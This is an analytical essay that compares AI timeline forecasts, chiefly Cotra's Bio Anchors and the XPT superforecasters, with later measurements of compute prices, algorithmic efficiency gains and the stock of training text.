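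The midpoints of the correction ranges multiply to 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4, which raises 0.4 to 3.8. The low ends give a factor of 6 and the high ends a factor of 13.5, so the corrected figure could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 5.4. She had good reason to be unsure of her hardware forecasts, which in 2020 she had called "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert.

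Cotra's correction was fairly accurate. At half utilization, Epoch AI's latest average comes to about 2.8 exaFLOP per dollar, seven times her original figure and about three-quarters of her corrected one. The average developer got slightly less computation per dollar than she predicted in 2022. Google, which designs its own chips and doesn't pay NVIDIA's profit margin, did better. Its TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar, or roughly 7 exaFLOP at half utilization. These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI counts the price of the chip without the server around it, which overstates computation per dollar, while a working life longer than two years would raise the figure.

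A tenfold error in this input is large. At Cotra's rate of decline, prices take more than eight years to fall that much. Like any error in a starting level, though, it moves the forecast date by much less.

### How much of the superforecasters' miss remains

Part of the superforecasters' error came from their starting data. The tournament question linked to a Wikipedia article on the price of computing, and many participants relied on an outdated version of it. One team wrote that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. One participant complained that most people were predicting future prices worse than those already available, and thought the difference in data fully explained why the 2024 forecasts were so far apart.

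Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the superforecasters' figure and Cotra's to the bulk discount, which the tournament's retail prices left out. The discount does explain a good part of the gap. Cotra's 3.8 is 5.4 times the superforecasters' median, and removing a discount of two to three times leaves a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. Her figure is also for a year later, which at her rate of decline accounts for another factor of 1.3. The remaining difference is 1.4 to 2.1 times, and Cotra's figure, converted to retail prices for 2024, falls within the superforecasters' range or just at its upper limit.

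However, the discount explains none of the factor-of-six miss against Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. Epoch AI used the graphics card's price at release, which is the same kind of price the tournament asked about.

The forecast error could be smaller, depending on the utilization assumed. The participants forecast the price of one GFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second), and converting that to FLOP per dollar requires assuming a hardware lifetime and a utilization. If the conversion assumed two years at full speed, the superforecasters' median of 0.7 exaFLOP per dollar corresponds to about nine cents per GFLOPS. If it assumed one-third utilization, as Cotra did in 2020, the median corresponds to about three cents. The AMD card cost about one and a half cents per GFLOPS, so the forecast price was too high by a factor of six in the first case and two in the second.

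With the same discount for utilization, Epoch AI's 4.2 exaFLOP per dollar falls to 1.4, just inside the superforecasters' 90% range. NVIDIA's GB200, a data-center chip that was reaching buyers in volume around the tournament's deadline, gives similar figures of about 4.1 exaFLOP per dollar at full speed and 1.4 at one-third. The superforecasters' median was therefore too pessimistic with or without the discount, but the observed value is well outside their range only without it. The 3.9 standard deviations are an upper bound on the size of the miss.

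### How fast the price falls

Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years from 2025. Hadshar inferred a halving time of 4.1 years from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. From the same starting price, halving every 2.5 years instead of every 4.1 years leads to a price about 17 times lower after 26 years.

The two forecasts don't cover quite the same improvements, though. Cotra expected chips specialized for AI to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that gain or slightly more would come from spending less of a chip's cost on moving data, and the rest from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The tournament question left such gains out. Adding a sixfold gain to the superforecasters' path shortens their halving time from 4.1 to 2.9 years.

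Epoch AI measured the halving time of the price of computation in an early study of 470 graphics processors, again in its 2023 study, and most recently for chips by date of purchase. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a rate equivalent to the price halving about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI estimates the price of a leading data-center chip by dividing that of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusting for inflation.

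| Chips measured | Halving time in years | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics processors, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 | 2.2 to 2.7 (95%) | Epoch AI |
| Best value on the market each month, same data | 2.95 | 2.5 to 3.5 (95%) | Epoch AI |
| Those common in AI research, same data | 2.1 | 1.5 to 3.1 (95%) | Epoch AI |
| 33 AI chips, 2010 to 2023 | 2.1 | 1.6 to 2.9 (90%) | Epoch AI |
| Leading data-center chips | 2.6 | not stated | Rahman |
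| All AI chips bought, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.3 (90%) | Epoch AI |

None of these measurements comes near 4.1 years. The closest match is an older estimate that Epoch AI cites, Bergal's 2019 figure of 4.4 years at 32 bits. Epoch AI has little confidence in the earlier estimates, which vary widely and use smaller datasets. Bergal's figure for one kind of 16-bit calculation was 1.8 years, and Epoch AI thinks its nine data points are too few to trust.

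The trend supports Cotra's 2.5 years. The superforecasters' range begins at 2.6 years, so it overlaps only with the slower measurements, and their median is outside every interval in the table. The intervals are for a past average, not future rates, but a median that far from all of them is hard to defend as a description of the 2020s.

Cotra's value may even be too slow for recent years, since the latest interval, 1.4 to 2.3 years, excludes it. But that estimate covers only three years, and most of the improvement came late. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Someone who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have concluded that prices had almost stopped falling.

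A longer comparison also gives the faster rate. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation. That means the price of computation halved every 1.7 years. But some of the gain came from circuits specialized for the matrix multiplication used in AI training, which chip designers can introduce only once. Buyers' choices may also explain part of the difference. In its study of 470 processors, Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had moved toward better chips over time, which would make the trend for AI chips look faster than the underlying progress in hardware. It therefore preferred a halving time of 2.5 years to the 2.1 years it had measured for chips used in AI research.

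All these measurements describe the near term, while the forecasts run to 2050 and beyond. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called Cotra's hardware forecast too optimistic because it assumed that prices would keep halving about every 2.5 years for fifty years. Some XPT teams had similar doubts. They expected progress to get harder as chips approach physical limits, and they worried that a war over Taiwan would raise prices. Cotra had less confidence in her forecast for the years after about 2040. But she and some of the teams also said that new technologies, such as computing with light, could restart the trend if it stalled.

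The superforecasters could still be right about the average to 2050. If the price halves every 2.5 years until 2030, it would have to halve about every five years over the following two decades to match their average halving time of 4.1 years.

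## Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a fixed result every 2 to 3.5 years, which makes each FLOP 1.2 to 1.4 times as productive each year. Most later estimates put the gain at 2 to 6 times a year, and some are far higher. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten mainly blames this input for her late date, saying that she assumed 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. About half of that gap comes from an adjustment Cotra made to her own evidence. The size of the other half depends on what counts as an algorithmic gain, which researchers disagree about.

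### Cotra's derivation

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less computation it had come to take to match the accuracy that the neural network AlexNet reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They retrained more than a dozen later networks and counted the FLOP each had used when it matched AlexNet. Cotra's account includes the six networks, AlexNet among them, that had been the most efficient of their time. The last of these, EfficientNet from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, or 44 times less computation in total. Over seven years, that is a halving about every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year.

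Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. On fixed hardware, commercial software for a class of planning problems had halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years. Someone familiar with Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields of computing also summarized it for Cotra, and the summary was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time, because all of this evidence came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody has trained a transformative system, so progress on one has to come indirectly from work on image classifiers and language models. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. For these reasons she raised her estimate from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years (Epoch AI's explainer gives two to three), a range that excludes her starting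 figure. She acknowledged that this adjustment was rough. She had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and she expected some readers to think the halving time should be shorter than 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown also thought their estimate might understate progress, at least for the systems that attracted the most investment. Their measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance, and they thought first-time achievements of this kind might represent gains of a hundredfold or more. Progress was also faster in the other fields they looked at. In machine translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, a halving every six months. They also found one weakness that made their estimate too high. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after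 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Correcting for this lengthens the halving time by less than two months.

### The faster estimates

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the published results of many vision models instead of retraining a few. Starting from a dataset of 124 models, it fits an equation in which accuracy depends on computation, the number of training images and the year. It measures algorithmic progress as the effect of the year with the other two held fixed. By this measure, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. The Direct Approach began with the same rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

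*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard English texts. It fitted a scaling law in which a later model performs as if it were larger and trained on more data. The computation needed to reach a given score halved an estimated every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The superforecasters in the XPT were closer to Cotra. Their forecasts for an image-recognition test imply a halving time of about 1.6 years.

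| Estimate | What the rate describes | Halving time | Gain per year | Range for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | a transformative system | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 times | no probability stated |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7 times | not stated |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | an image-recognition test | 1.6 years | 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 (90%) |
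| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | published vision models | 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Direct Approach, first version | general input to the model | 9 months | 2.5 times | 2.2 to 5.6 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | published language models | 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |

Both early forecasts were too slow compared with the measured rate for language models. The slow end of the language-model interval, 1.8 times a year, is above both Cotra's fastest assumption, 1.4, and the superforecasters' upper limit. The vision interval is wider and just reaches 1.4. The tournament question was about images, though, so a rate for language models cannot show that the superforecasters were wrong about what they were asked. As with spending, the measured trend also lies mostly before the forecasts, so the forecasters mainly misjudged progress already under way.

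The middle of Cotra's range, which Davidson adopted, is a halving time of 2.5 years, or 30 months. Her source gave 16 months, and the language study gave 8.4 months. Each figure is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 1.9, so on a logarithmic scale about half of the error comes from her adjustment and half was already in the evidence she adjusted.

### Whether AlexNet was too easy

Astral Codex Ten explains the half that came from the source by arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, that pushing the frontier is a hard one, and that measured progress is faster on hard tasks. The argument rests on a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, who used their fitted equation to estimate how fast the computation needed for various levels of accuracy had fallen. The halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 at 80%, 5.4 at 84%, and 0.67 at 88%, so the rate changes by more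 than a factor of ten from the easiest level to the hardest.

The rate rises by less than half between 60% and 84%, and almost all of the change comes in the last step, to 88%. Early networks might have needed almost unlimited computation to reach 88%, so the rate at that level tends to become extremely high. A halving time of 0.67 months would mean that the computation needed falls by a factor of more than 200,000 every year.

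AlexNet's accuracy on the same measure was about 63%. At that level, Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives a halving time of nearly 8 months, while Hernandez and Brown measured 16. Because both figures are for the same level of difficulty, the ease of the task cannot explain the twofold difference. Hernandez and Brown repeated their calculation for ResNet-50, a more accurate network from 2015, and got 17 months.

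Erdil and Besiroglu's other explanation fits better. Hernandez and Brown trained every network with modern software, which gave the old ones improvements their designers never had and so made later progress look smaller. They acknowledged that their copy of AlexNet, for example, probably started from better initial settings than the original. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded retrained copies and used only the original results. Their study therefore compares what researchers of each period achieved with all the tools they had, while Hernandez and Brown's compares only the network designs.

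### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly rate makes sense only if an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Suppose a new algorithm needs C / f(C) FLOP to match what the old one does with C FLOP. If f is always 2, the new algorithm is twice as efficient at any scale. If f grows with C, the new algorithm saves a larger proportion in larger runs, so the measured gain rises every year that developers train bigger models, even if nobody invents a better algorithm.

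*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical case in which the Transformer beats the older LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and make no further algorithmic changes. A researcher who fits a trend to the data would find an extra tenfold gain over seven years, or almost 40% a year, even though the algorithms did not improve after the switch.

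Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models and removing one improvement at a time, such as a newer activation function or optimizer. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from LSTM to Transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Even with generous estimates from other papers of the gains from better data and tokenization, the total at small scale stays below 100. Extending the 2024 language study's trend gives a factor of about 22,000 by 2023.

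The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a series of sizes. The Transformer needed 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a factor of 352. The shift of computation from larger models to more text, which followed the Chinchilla work of 2022, also brings gains that grow with scale, and it contributes a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. All the improvements that don't depend on scale contribute another 2.6. Together these factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. That leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained.

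This result depends on extrapolating over several orders of magnitude of computation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Gundlach and colleagues also concede that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale and that better settings could shrink the gap. The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues gives a very different estimate of the Transformer's gain at 10^22 FLOP, 6.6 with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 28. However, that fit gives the Transformer the same proportional advantage in prediction error at every scale, so it could not have shown the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues observed.

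When efficiency gains depend on scale, their growth rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models of one fixed design, a "mixture of experts" Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each word. The developer's algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer, and both rates are correct, because the models' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale while their advantage over the ordinary Transformer is always twofold.

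Cotra's model does imply a starting point. She stated her requirement in 2020 FLOP, and language models already used Transformers by then, so the switch from LSTMs should not count towards later gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains from 2017 to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to that switch. The remaining factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to about 10 over those six years, or roughly 1.5 times a year. That is slightly above the top of Cotra's range and well below the 3 times a year that critics usually compare with her range.

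### What counts as an algorithm

The 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an even lower figure. It puts the total gain from changes to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, which is inside Cotra's range. The essay relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it is hardly independent support. Its author also wrote it quickly and has no experience of training language models.

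The figure is low partly because the definition is narrow. It excludes techniques that let models handle longer texts, software tuned to particular chips, better training data and everything developers do after the main training run. Some of these matter a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues, whose survey stops in 2023, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the later shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as ten times more training computation would, although such models also cost more to run. Cotra described ordinary progress as gradual improvement in "architectures and learning algorithms". She may have been nearly right about that progress but greatly underestimated how much more developers get from each FLOP, which is what affects her forecast date.

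A wide definition can also count the same gain twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4 times a year. His team had published a figure of 1.68 in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's doubling time of 16 months. The essay objects that his guess probably includes gains that belong under hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, falls to 40% because they are harder to connect, and then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. An engineer might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But a modeler who multiplies it by the growth in spending will overstate total progress, because the new software only restored the original utilization. This is a guess about what Amodei counted, but models that forecast utilization as part of the price of computation do risk counting such gains twice.

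Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost roughly $43,000, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it for $73. That 600-fold saving over seven years is a halving every nine months. The rate is similar to the 2024 language study's, but it doesn't confirm that result because a saving in dollars includes cheaper hardware. Only the total saving is known, but the essay suggests that it combines a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuning and 8-fold from better data. If that guess is right, algorithms and data together improved 40-fold, or 1.7 times a year.

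### Developers who choose their own scale

Estimates based on published models can also be biased because companies decide how much computation and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. A company with excellent algorithms may release the best model with a modest amount of data, while a weaker rival needs far more to keep up. In a sample of such companies, larger datasets go with worse algorithms, so data appear less useful than they are. The fitted equation then overestimates improvement over time, which is its measure of algorithmic progress. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, the equation underestimates progress.

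Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 language study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The method estimated 93% when the correlation between data and the quality of algorithms was -0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Stronger correlations produced errors of up to about a factor of four. The exact size of the errors depends on how much Whitfill assumed algorithms vary between companies, and nobody has measured the real variation.

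He also offers some evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, prediction error falls with more data at an exponent of about 0.37, but the 2024 fit has an exponent of about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimate may be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole rate by that factor would leave a gain of only 12% a year, slower than Cotra's slowest assumption. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold error is also hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown still found a gain of 1.7 times a year, and they retrained their networks themselves, so companies' choices of scale can hardly have distorted their result. A smaller overstatement is quite possible.

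### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates are for catching up, which means using less computation to match what another model has already done. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, measured this for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher found the models that reached the score with less computation than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's confidence in each score was nearly 60-fold.

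A critic objected that a few wasteful models drove the result, in particular Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so that any later model would look efficient by comparison. The researcher repeated the analysis without either model and got 16 again for the median and 44 for the average, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other complaint still stands. Among the scores that counted towards the average, the yearly gain ranged from about 9 times to about 30,000 times, so the method gives little information about any particular score. The two did make similar forecasts for one specific score. The critic expected the computation needed to reach it to fall about 13-fold in a year, with an 80% range of roughly 4 to 60.

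Catching up is faster for reasons that don't help the leading developer. Others can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the cost of the large one never appears in the small one's total. Newer models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. Reasoning models move some of the cost from training to use. Cotra and Davidson needed the gain available to whoever trains the largest model, so 16 to 60 times a year is an answer to a different question. (Hernandez and Brown measured a kind of catching up too, but with a target seven years old and without these shortcuts.)

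*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains in algorithmic efficiency among the most capable models. It combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and compares models that a developer trained by the same method at different sizes. Only computation varies within such a family, so the slope k measures how much ability rises with a given proportional increase in computation. Subtracting the gain due to added computation from the progress of the most capable models leaves 0.297 units of ability a year due to algorithms. With k at 0.168, efficiency rises by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

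Small differences in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. The researchers used three model families from Meta, with four models in each. The first two Llama families have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which give 5-fold and 4-fold gains a year. Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which gives a 20-fold gain. The researchers distrust that family but found no good reason to drop it. Their overall range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, which are not necessarily the most capable models, the central estimate is 9-fold and the range is 3-fold to 40-fold. Unlike the 2024 study, this one measures benchmark scores, so it includes part of what developers gain after the main training run, which is a good reason for its estimate to be higher.

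### How well the ranges cover one another

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, preferred equation | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, ten best equations | 2.9 times | 1.6 to 256 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured from LSTMs | 2.1 times | not stated |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
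| MIRI researcher, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (80%, forecast for the next year) |

The 2024 interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year covers the vision estimate, Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 and, barely, the benchmark study's 6. It leaves out the estimate of 9, every catch-up figure and the rate of roughly 1.5 since the Transformer. Epoch AI's current 80% range for the Direct Approach, 1.8 to 6.0, is almost the same and leaves out the same estimates. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the method or the definition is wrong, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in method and definition.

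The 2024 study already contained a sign of this. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten equations that best predicted held-out data, the interval for the halving time widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6 months. Because the ten equations fit the data about equally well, the wider interval better reflected the uncertainty that a forecasting model should take as input.

Only the range of 1 to 50 covers nearly all the central estimates, including Cotra's, but it excludes very little. In the invented example at the start, if spending growth and the fall in hardware prices are held constant, the date is 24 years away with no algorithmic progress and less than five years away with a 50-fold gain each year.

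## The stock of text for training

Bio Anchors assumes that developers will have enough text to train on. In November 2022 a group at Epoch AI forecast that the best text would run out before 2026. That didn't happen, and by June 2024 the group had raised its estimate of usable text about thirtyfold and moved the date to around 2028. The first forecast is harder to judge than those for spending or chip prices, because the group based it on assumptions it called unrealistic at the time.

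### How the 2022 study set its dates

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared two quantities. One is the number of unique words in the largest training dataset, which grows quickly. The other is the stock, meaning all the text a developer could use, which grows slowly. The stock is exhausted in the year when a single dataset becomes as large as the stock. The study refined an earlier blog post, which had concluded that there was only enough good text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. (Several XPT teams had a similar shortage in mind when they forecast low spending.)

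The group projected demand in two ways. The first extended the historical trend. The largest datasets had doubled every 15.8 months (90% range 11.2 to 20.9), or grown about 69% a year, and had reached 2 trillion words by October 2022. The second started from a projection of training computation and assumed that developers would follow the Chinchilla result, in which the best dataset size grows with the square root of computation, so ten times the computation means about three times the text.

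The group estimated the stock by combining five models. It estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds 96 trillion words (90% range 45 to 284 trillion), and that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds 221 trillion (range 52 to 6,530 trillion). Its estimates were about 2,000 trillion words for everything that internet users have written and 146,000 trillion for all digitally recorded speech. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words (range 69 to 71,000 trillion). The group had the least trust in the models behind the high end. It suggested that a single rich company such as Google could very likely get 100 trillion words, and that getting 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort that included recording phone calls and private messages.

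Language models did better when trained on books and papers than on ordinary web pages, so the study also estimated a much smaller "high-quality" stock. Its working definition was text that had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editors or upvotes from readers. Nobody had counted such text directly, so the group estimated the words in digitized books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), scientific papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion). Based on the make-up of three well-known training datasets, it assumed that these three kinds form 30% to 50% of a good dataset, and scaled up their total to match. The result was 9 trillion words, with a 90% range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

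In this method, web text makes up the other 50% to 70% of the imagined dataset, so its amount depends on the amount of books, papers and code, not on any measurement of the web. The central estimate implies roughly 4.5 to 6.3 trillion words of good web text, while Common Crawl contains 96 trillion words. Finding a way to pick out more good pages would increase the stock.

The study gives the exhaustion dates as decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024. Its "low-quality" stock is the combined estimate for all text.

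| Stock | Demand from past growth (90% range) | Demand from projected computation (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

The size of the low-quality stock is uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, yet the first date range for when it runs out spans only eleven years. A dataset that doubles every 15.8 months grows a thousandfold in about thirteen years, so even a large error in the stock moves the date by only a few years.

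The study's projected dates for high-quality text are somewhat earlier than its own headline figures imply. A dataset of 2 trillion words in October 2022 that grows by 69% a year would catch up with a stock of 9 trillion words, growing by 4% to 5% a year, in late 2025. The published median is more than a year earlier, so the projection presumably started from a larger dataset or assumed faster growth.

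### What became of the high-quality category

By a loose count, the forecast came true almost on schedule. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 English words per token, that is about 12 trillion words, more than the study's estimate of 9 trillion for the entire stock. The release date falls within both ranges. A year later, Meta disclosed about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and the Chinese company Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Each is around 30 trillion words, well above the study's upper limit of 17 trillion.

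A developer can't train on more good text than exists, so either these datasets included a lot of repeated and ordinary web text, or the stock of good text was larger than the study's stated range.

Repetition certainly explains some of the difference, because the study counted unique words, while developers usually disclose the total number of tokens a model processed. Educating Silicon, a blog that made its own estimate of the world's text in 2024, gives the example of FineWeb, a filtered English selection from Common Crawl with 15 trillion tokens. Removing all duplicates would leave only 3 to 4 trillion. If Llama 3's training data was as repetitive, it was far below the threshold, and the stock had not run out in 2024 even by the study's own definition.

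The forecasters had stopped using the category of high-quality text before either range could be checked. In April 2024 a Stanford University report drew headlines for a prediction, taken from Epoch AI's work, that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year. That week Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and a co-author of the 2022 study, told a reporter that public text would last another five or six years. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reports that he said the group had become less sure that training only on high-quality text mattered much and thought broader kinds might be enough.

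The dates failed mainly because the threshold, "high-quality" text, had no fixed meaning. It referred to the text developers used in 2022, and they later began using other text. If the 2024 definition of usable text is the right one, both ranges ended in 2025 before the stock ran out, and the forecast was too early. This is one of the few cases in which a forecast range was short enough to show within three years that the event would come later than predicted.

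### The 2024 revision

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means adjusted for quality and for repeated use of the same text. The paper gives an 80% range of 2026 to 2032 for when this stock would be fully used.

The post explains most of the change with two findings from 2023. First, carefully filtered web text can train a model better than curated books and papers. Because the web is so much larger, this raised the high-quality stock from about 10 trillion tokens to about 50 trillion. Second, a model can go through the same data several times without learning much less from it, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Together these give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, so either something else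 accounts for the rest of the 300 trillion or the factors are rounded.

The first finding alone would have put the stock far outside the old estimate's range. The 2022 range of 4.6 to 17 trillion words has a standard deviation of about 0.40 on the logarithmic scale, so a stock five times the median lies four standard deviations above it. The range allowed for errors in counting books, papers and code, but not for the chance that the count should have included more of the web.

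Other estimates are close to the new figure. The blog Educating Silicon used what it calls "extremely crude reasoning" to guess that there were 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text. It also guessed that all public text in all languages would total at most 100 to 200 trillion. Dividing Epoch AI's 300 trillion by the two-to-five-fold allowance for reuse gives 60 to 150 trillion.

Private text could also be used for training. In the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, about as much as their upper estimate for the indexed web, for a total of perhaps 3,000 trillion. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because training on private messages would violate users' privacy, the text is of lower quality, and it is split among rival companies.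 Even if a developer could use all of it, the shortage would be delayed by only about a year and a half, which implies that demand grows slightly more than twofold a year.

The group's estimate of demand changed less than its estimate of the stock. As before, the group extended the historical trend and derived a dataset size from projected computation, but it now merged the two into one projection. By that projection, there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which the group expected in 2028.

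It also modeled what developers would choose to maximize profit. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. But a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run for customers, so companies "overtrain". Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly ten times the rule. If developers overtrained by a factor of 5, they would use up the stock by 2027, and if they overtrained by a factor of 100, by 2025. The second case has not happened in any training run whose size is public.

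The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, but the projected date for running out of text moved by only four years. At the 2022 study's growth rate of 69% a year, a thirtyfold larger stock would have lasted six and a half years longer. Faster growth in demand offset some of that gain. Sevilla's April 2024 figure for growth in demand was 200% a year.

### A premise the forecasters doubted

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, the post that accompanied the 2022 study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) warned that all their conclusions, including the dates, relied on "unrealistic assumptions". They assumed that trends in data use and production would continue and that nobody would make major advances in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. They also polled some of Epoch AI's staff, who gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly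 slow the growth of training computation by 2040.

The dates therefore estimate when the text will run out if these trends continue. If the trends don't continue, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, so it would be unfair to count it as a miss.

The first part of the condition held until 2025. The largest disclosed datasets grew about sixteenfold in two and a half years, from 2 trillion words in late 2022. This was much faster than the historical trend, though part of the growth may be repetition. Whether the second part held is arguable. Better filters for web text are an advance of the kind the group had excluded, and the study's list of limitations mentions finding "better ways to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources". Reusing text is less clearly an advance, because models could presumably already learn from a second pass in 2022, and researchers only measured this later.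 If reuse is not an advance, some of the error came from misjudging what was already possible in 2022.

Parts of a conditional forecast can still be wrong even if the forecast no longer applies because its conditions were not met. The stock estimate covered text that existed in 2022, so it did not depend on any future trend. The group later reported that the estimate was too low. The dates based on it would have been too early even if nobody had made any advance after 2022.

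If forecasters can blame every failure on a premise they doubted from the start, no outcome can count against them, so they should also give an unconditional forecast. This group did, at 20%. That forecast is open until 2040 and looks reasonable so far, since the computation used for frontier language models has kept growing. Running out of text would not stop growth at once. The 2024 post calculates that developers could train larger models on a fixed dataset and gain as much as they would from up to two more orders of magnitude of well-balanced scaling.

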